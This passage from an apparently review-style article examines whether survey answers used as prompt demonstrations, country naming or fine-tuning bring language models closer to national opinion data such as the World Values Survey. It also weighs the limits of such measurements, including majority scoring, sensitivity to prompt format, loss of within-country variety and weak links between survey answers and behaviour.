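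The researchers also tested both versions with and without the person's nationality. Adding it made a large difference to the prompts with raw answers but only a modest one to the prompts with descriptions. So the model had not inferred from the raw answers most of what it could infer from a country's name, which counts against the idea that a few answers are enough to evoke a whole cultural profile. However, these answers came from individuals, and the researchers did not choose them for their similarity to the test question.

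The most favourable recent evidence comes from researchers who were not promoting a method of their own. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the answers of 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries, using prompts that described each group. They then added the same group's answers to three related WVS questions. Adding these answers more often improved both average accuracy and the evenness of accuracy across countries, whereas prompting in the local language usually improved accuracy, but its effect depended on the model. As with Wang and colleagues' 14B model, survey answers helped even when the prompt already identified the people.

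### Naming the country to newer models

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. No published experiment appears to have run Choenni and Shutova's method on the leading models of 2026. Abels and colleagues come closest. Their main experiment includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but they report the comparison with raw answers as a single set of curves rather than separately for each model.

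Wedgwood and colleagues provide better evidence on how such models respond to a country's name. They asked models to answer as a person from a country, asked them to predict that person's answer, or simply told them that the user came from there. They measured how far each prompt moved a model's answers from its English default and how much closer it brought them to the survey, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

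| Prompt | GPT-5.4: moved | GPT-5.4: closer by | Claude Sonnet 4.6: moved | Claude Sonnet 4.6: closer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is from the country | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| Predict that person's answer | 0.261 | 0.073 | 0.209 | 0.019 |

Most of the change in the models' answers did not bring them closer to the survey. Some of it came from language, because the researchers asked most questions in the local language. Changing the language alone moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average. With Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, stating the user's country left the answers slightly further from the survey than the default answers.

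The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. For those last three countries, about a quarter of Qwen3-235B's predictions of people's answers improved and about 40% got worse. Wedgwood and colleagues think models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries more easily than the small and selective adjustments these three require.

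### Why the results differ

Demonstrations and country names both produced most of their improvement in countries whose answers were far from the model's default. Zhao and colleagues' demonstrations did not improve alignment with US answers, and naming the country improved it only slightly in the newer models.

The choice of examples explains much of the disagreement about how well demonstrations work. Related answers helped in the original experiment, in Zhao and colleagues' WVS test and in Jian and colleagues' study, while random ones helped little in Seo and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues' examples fall between related and random, because their pool of 65 questions contains fewer close matches than the 236 other probes available in the original experiment. Near-duplicate questions can therefore account for less of the 14B model's 1.7-point gain, which makes the gain more impressive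 than it looks.

The model's ability also matters, but it does not by itself determine whether the method works. Llama3-8B did well in the original experiment, while in Wang and colleagues' test a reasoning model built on a later Llama of the same size scored lower with survey answers in the prompt than without them. The later model had already been told which country it was answering for, and it had to choose among all the options on the scale rather than between two halves. An example that moves a model from "agree" to "strongly agree" does not change the original score but can lower the score in Wang and colleagues' test.

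Only Seo and colleagues have directly compared demonstrations with role prompting, and they used random examples. The two methods may work better on different topics. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, naming a country worked best on questions about religion, where national differences are well known, and poorly on questions about trust in institutions. For example, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high level of trust in China. A few survey answers about the courts, the police and the press would give a model the information it lacks on this topic.

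## Whether survey answers measure a model's cultural values

In experiments with in-context examples, researchers count a model as improved when its answers move closer to a country's survey results. This improvement matters beyond the survey only if the results describe the country well and the model's answers help predict how the model behaves elsewhere. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and both hold only in part.

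### What a majority answer leaves out

Suppose 51% of people in one country agree with a statement and 49% disagree, while in another country 95% agree and 5% disagree. Under the majority scoring that Choenni and Shutova used, the target for both countries is "agree". A model that always answers "agree" gets a perfect score for each, but it overstates agreement by 49 percentage points in the first country and by 5 in the second. The score based on the Wasserstein distance would be 0.51 for the first country and 0.95 for the second.

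Majority scoring can also penalize an accurate model. A model that agreed in 51% of its replies would match the first country's split of answers exactly, yet 49% of its replies would count as wrong. If demonstrations then made it agree every time, the original experiment would record a 100% reduction in error.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, avoid this problem by comparing the share of a population that favours something with the share of a model's replies that favour it. They ask the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, label each imagined reply as for or against, and correlate the results with the survey across many topics. However, a model that overstated support by 20 points on every topic could still correlate perfectly with the survey. Most pairs of countries in the study also correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model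 that copied one country's opinions would score well for most of the others.

Training on survey answers can worsen the loss of minority views. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, gave six small open models descriptions of real WVS respondents from 14 countries, including their age, sex, education and social class, and asked the models to answer as those people. They then fine-tuned the models on the answers of 20 other respondents per country and repeated the test. Alignment with the real respondents rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the variety of answers collapsed.

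| Measure | Real respondents | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between answers for people from different countries (0–100) | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 50% | 39–42% | 46–58% |
| Number of different options used | 3.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 |

The human figure of 37.9 includes differences between individuals as well as between countries, so the fall reflects a loss of both. The models did not always choose the majority answer. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. "Trust somewhat" would have earned a higher alignment score, so a preference for high-scoring answers cannot explain this result.

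Zhang and colleagues did not test demonstrations. These can be changed for each country, so they need not make countries look alike. But a prompt that contains only majority answers gives the model no information about how many people disagree, so it does not prevent the model from understating how much answers vary within a country.

### Countries, languages and the people in them

Even a full answer distribution describes a country well only if it makes sense to group people by country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They calculated how closely each model's answers matched each respondent's, then tested how well the respondent's country and 15 social characteristics predicted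 the match.

Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was about as much as the 15 characteristics combined, or more. Country and the characteristics together explained between 28% and 43%. The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, and the gap between them was wider than the gap between any two income, education or religious groups. Reweighting the countries to have the same social make-up barely reduced these differences.

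These results support the use of countries, but a national figure still leaves out most of the variation, which remained unexplained even with all 16 predictors. Country explained much less for most of the models on 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as the importance of tradition or success, so its apparent influence evidently depends on which values are measured.

Survey researchers also disagree about whether nations are useful units for comparing values. According to Wightman and colleagues, Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defended nations in 2021 as powerful cultural units. Yao and colleagues' results from four Asian samples fall between these positions. Value profiles differed by 0.306 on average between demographic groups within a culture, and by 0.354 between cultures.

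Comparing countries also requires the questions to work the same way everywhere. If several questions are supposed to measure one attitude, people's answers to them should correlate about equally strongly in every country. In a 2016 study, Alemán and Woods found that the WVS value scales fail this test outside advanced post-industrial democracies. That weakens claims that a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan on the Inglehart–Welzel map. It is less of a problem for a before-and-after comparison with one country's answers to one question. But it is a problem for demonstrations, because a model that has learned from American or German text which opinions go together may draw the wrong conclusions from a few answers given in Pakistan.

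Using one language to represent one country adds further error. The pairings in the original study leave out the many Bengali speakers in India and the German speakers in Austria and Switzerland. They also pair Pakistan with Urdu, which is the first language of fewer than one in ten Pakistanis. Portugal and Brazil have distinct patterns of values, so a prompt in Portuguese has no single correct national answer. Rystrøm and colleagues chose Portuguese partly because of this difference, and they scored the model's Portuguese answers against each country separately and against all speakers together.

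### How the question is put

The second assumption is that a model has something like a settled position for the survey to detect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options and switched between asking for an option's number and asking for its text, neither of which changes a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, so a trivial change of format could move a model's answers further than a country typically differs from the average.

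A model's answers also depend on the options it is given. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between them. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy among 11 countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The probes in the original demonstration experiment also force a choice between two answers, so some of the "values" they record may be positions the model would not take if it could decline to choose.

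In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried three styles of prompt on 206 WVS questions: a plain question, one that supplied the opening words of the model's reply, and one that included a worked example about which animal lives in water. The answers often changed with the style, though larger models were steadier. The published averages do not isolate the effect of the irrelevant example, but studies of demonstrations could use a similar control, with five examples that have no cultural content. The random demonstrations in the original experiment are only a partial control, because they still contained the country's answers.

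How researchers collect and score a model's replies can reverse their conclusion about it. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models 143 WVS questions. He asked for only a number in some prompts and for reasons first in others. He also compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, with sampling, which lets the replies vary. The table shows the average squared difference between each model's answers and those of Americans, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

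| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasons first, greedy | Reasons first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the American and British publics differ by 0.009, and the German and Iranian publics by 0.069. With reasons and sampling, Mistral 7B looks about as close to Americans as another Western country would be, but with greedy decoding instead of sampling, it is much further from them than Germans are from Iranians. Sampling gave the closer match in all eight comparisons, though part of its advantage may come from averaging varied replies, which pulls a model toward the middle of the scale, where national averages tend to lie.

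Libovický found that this measure takes about 100 sampled replies to stabilize, and that a measure based on whole distributions takes several hundred. The original experiment used ten replies per question, so its result for any single question is noisy.

Some comparisons remain useful even when scores are unstable. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models pairs of defensible choices in everyday scenarios and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. A finding that one model is more traditional than another may therefore hold when the format changes, even if a finding that a model's answers are close to Romania's does not. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers announce their tests in advance and deliberately try to break their own results, but they do not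 conclude that survey tests are fundamentally invalid.

### Whether some values predict others

Demonstrations can work only if a country's answers to some questions help a model predict that country's answers to others. Khan and colleagues tested a version of this idea with Hofstede's six dimensions. They divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model fill in the VSM13 as people from its assigned countries would. They clustered the countries using all six dimensions, then did so again with every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when two sets of clusters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they are identical.

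Clusters based on only one or a few dimensions agreed with those based on all six at close to chance level. Agreement rose above 0.8 only when the smaller set included most of the six. The same was true of survey results from real people, so the models did not cause the low agreement. The test also inflates agreement because the full set includes the smaller one. Clusters based on five dimensions will tend to match those based on six even if those five don't help predict the sixth.

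This is evidence against the hypothesis that a few majority answers evoke a country's whole cultural profile. It is weaker evidence against choosing demonstrations as Choenni and Shutova did, because the most successful demonstrations were often about nearly the same subject as the test question, while Hofstede's dimensions are meant to capture different things.

People's opinions on different questions are correlated to some extent, but in several cases the correlations in models' answers are too strong. Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated conversations for models, and then measured the distance between the tables of correlations. The tables for any two countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while those for the models were about 1.1 to 2.1 from the human data. The overall strength of the correlations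 was about 1.66 for people, but 2.80 for Mistral 7B in the set-up that best matched American averages and 3.33 for Qwen when it gave only numbers.

A model with such rigid patterns might respond readily to demonstrations but draw the wrong inference from them. Given a country's answers about religion, for example, it could move too far toward traditional answers on working mothers. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Correlations among individuals are also an imperfect guide, because two opinions can correlate within a country but not across countries, and demonstrations depend on the pattern across countries.

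Khan and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to the use of demonstrations, in which they tried to steer the five models toward each of 15 countries. They first instructed the models to answer from each country's cultural perspective. They then used the program DSPy to build a prompt with worked examples from half of the questions and people's answers to them. With the instruction, the average distance between a model and a human public was 6.14 times the average distance between two human publics, compared with 1.94 times with the optimized examples.

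Examples therefore seem to have helped a great deal, although the two figures may not cover the same questions. Even so, another country's answers would, on average, have been a better estimate of a country's opinions than a steered model's answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Daryani and colleagues showed that newer models estimate a named country's answer percentages much more accurately, but that tests what a model knows about a country, not which opinions it expresses by default.

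### From survey answers to behaviour

A person who tells an interviewer that family is very important may also vote, spend and argue accordingly, but Libovický points out that nothing guarantees a language model's survey answers will match its other behavior. Shen and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo write everyday scenarios for WVS questions, each with two possible actions. In one scenario for the family question, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. The models being tested rated each action, and the researchers compared the ratings with the models' survey answers.

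The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Two Qwen models reached about 0.4 with one method of collecting answers, while some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. The scenarios are artificial, and a person who values family could reasonably choose the care home, so a perfect correlation was unlikely. Still, Didenko and colleagues cite similarly weak results from other researchers, including a study that compared models' stated values with their behaviour in a donation task.

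Training studies test whether changing a model's survey answers also changes its behaviour. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used WVS answers to train a separate add-on to a model's weights for each of ten cultures. They then tested every add-on on every culture's data for detecting offensive language. If the add-ons had learned something specific to each culture from the survey answers, the Korean add-on should have done best on Korean posts, and likewise for the other cultures.

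There was little sign of this with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, a culture's own add-on scored 76% as high as whichever add-on did best on that culture's posts. Adding short scenarios about local etiquette from the NormAd dataset raised the figure to 89%. The gain was only two points for the Gemma and Qwen models, and adding Wikipedia articles as well left all three models at or below their survey-only figures.

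The 76% result shows that another culture's survey answers often worked better than the target culture's own. The original demonstration experiment lacked this comparison, which here went against the idea that the source of the answers matters. Adilazuarda and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that survey training homogenizes cultures, but their measure cannot show that. If all ten add-ons behaved identically, each would tie for best and the score would be 100%. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of homogenization because they compared the answers themselves.

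The claimed harm to factual knowledge is also uncertain. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Llama chat model's average score fell from 45.4 to 42.8 after survey training. (The paper's text describes this as an improvement, but its table shows a fall.) Training on NormAd alone cut the score to 19.6, and training on all three sources together raised it to 52.6. A few thousand texts about customs are unlikely to change a model's knowledge of chemistry and mathematics that much. The researchers attribute the steepest falls to models following instructions less well, which could also explain the smaller fall after survey training.

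Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They used ten basic values, such as security and achievement, instead of countries. For each value, they trained three small models to give it the lowest rating on a six-point scale while keeping their usual ratings for the other nine. They then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. A model trained to rate security lowest, for instance, should become more critical of someone who refuses to lend money to a friend to protect their own finances.

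Judgements moved in the expected direction by an average of 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 points for the three models, on a scale based on the probability of each verdict. Training on conformity did not move judgements in the expected direction for any of the three, although their survey ratings had changed as intended. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about obeying rules or holding back, and rewrote them to describe positive actions. All three models then shifted slightly in the expected direction. In a set of text-based games, models trained to value achievement less scored fewer points, but training on power had mixed effects.

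The two training studies are compatible. Nie and colleagues pushed one value to an extreme and tested it on conflicts that GPT-4o had labelled as involving it. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained on moderate national differences across many subjects, most of which have little bearing on whether a post is offensive. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the fall in their content-moderation scores. Survey answers can affect behaviour when the behaviour clearly involves the same value, but this does not mean that an untrained model's answers predict its behaviour.

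### Realistic situations and the case for surveys

An alternative is to ask people about concrete situations and have them explain their answers. Participants in Yao and colleagues' study chose situations they considered realistic, important and distinctive in their own culture, ranked the values involved and wrote a response. This captures differences that an agree-or-disagree question misses. For example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean was concerned with accuracy and the Chinese participant with social harm and public order. A model that had learned only their shared answer would have no basis for predicting where they might disagree.

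The rankings were most similar when two responses came from the same culture and concerned the same topic. This fits the finding that related demonstrations worked better than random ones. Participants also reported their own values and, separately, the values they thought their community held. Models playing members of a culture usually came closer to the perceived community values. Because WVS respondents give their own views, a model could be good at reproducing what people think their community values and still do badly on the survey.

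Detailed data of this kind are expensive, and Yao and colleagues, who sought a broad mix of people, do not claim that their sample represents national populations. The WVS and its European counterpart have samples from 92 countries, which Rystrøm and colleagues describe as nationally representative for gender, age, education and religion. Researchers can also download the survey data and put the same questions to each new model, which is how they found many of the problems described here.

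Wightman and colleagues warn that current models have very likely memorized the WVS's public questions and results, along with papers that use them to test models. They chose the European Social Survey partly for that reason. Memorization would affect demonstrations in particular, because five American answers might help a model recall the published American results. That would raise its score on the survey without changing how it discusses religion or working mothers in conversation.
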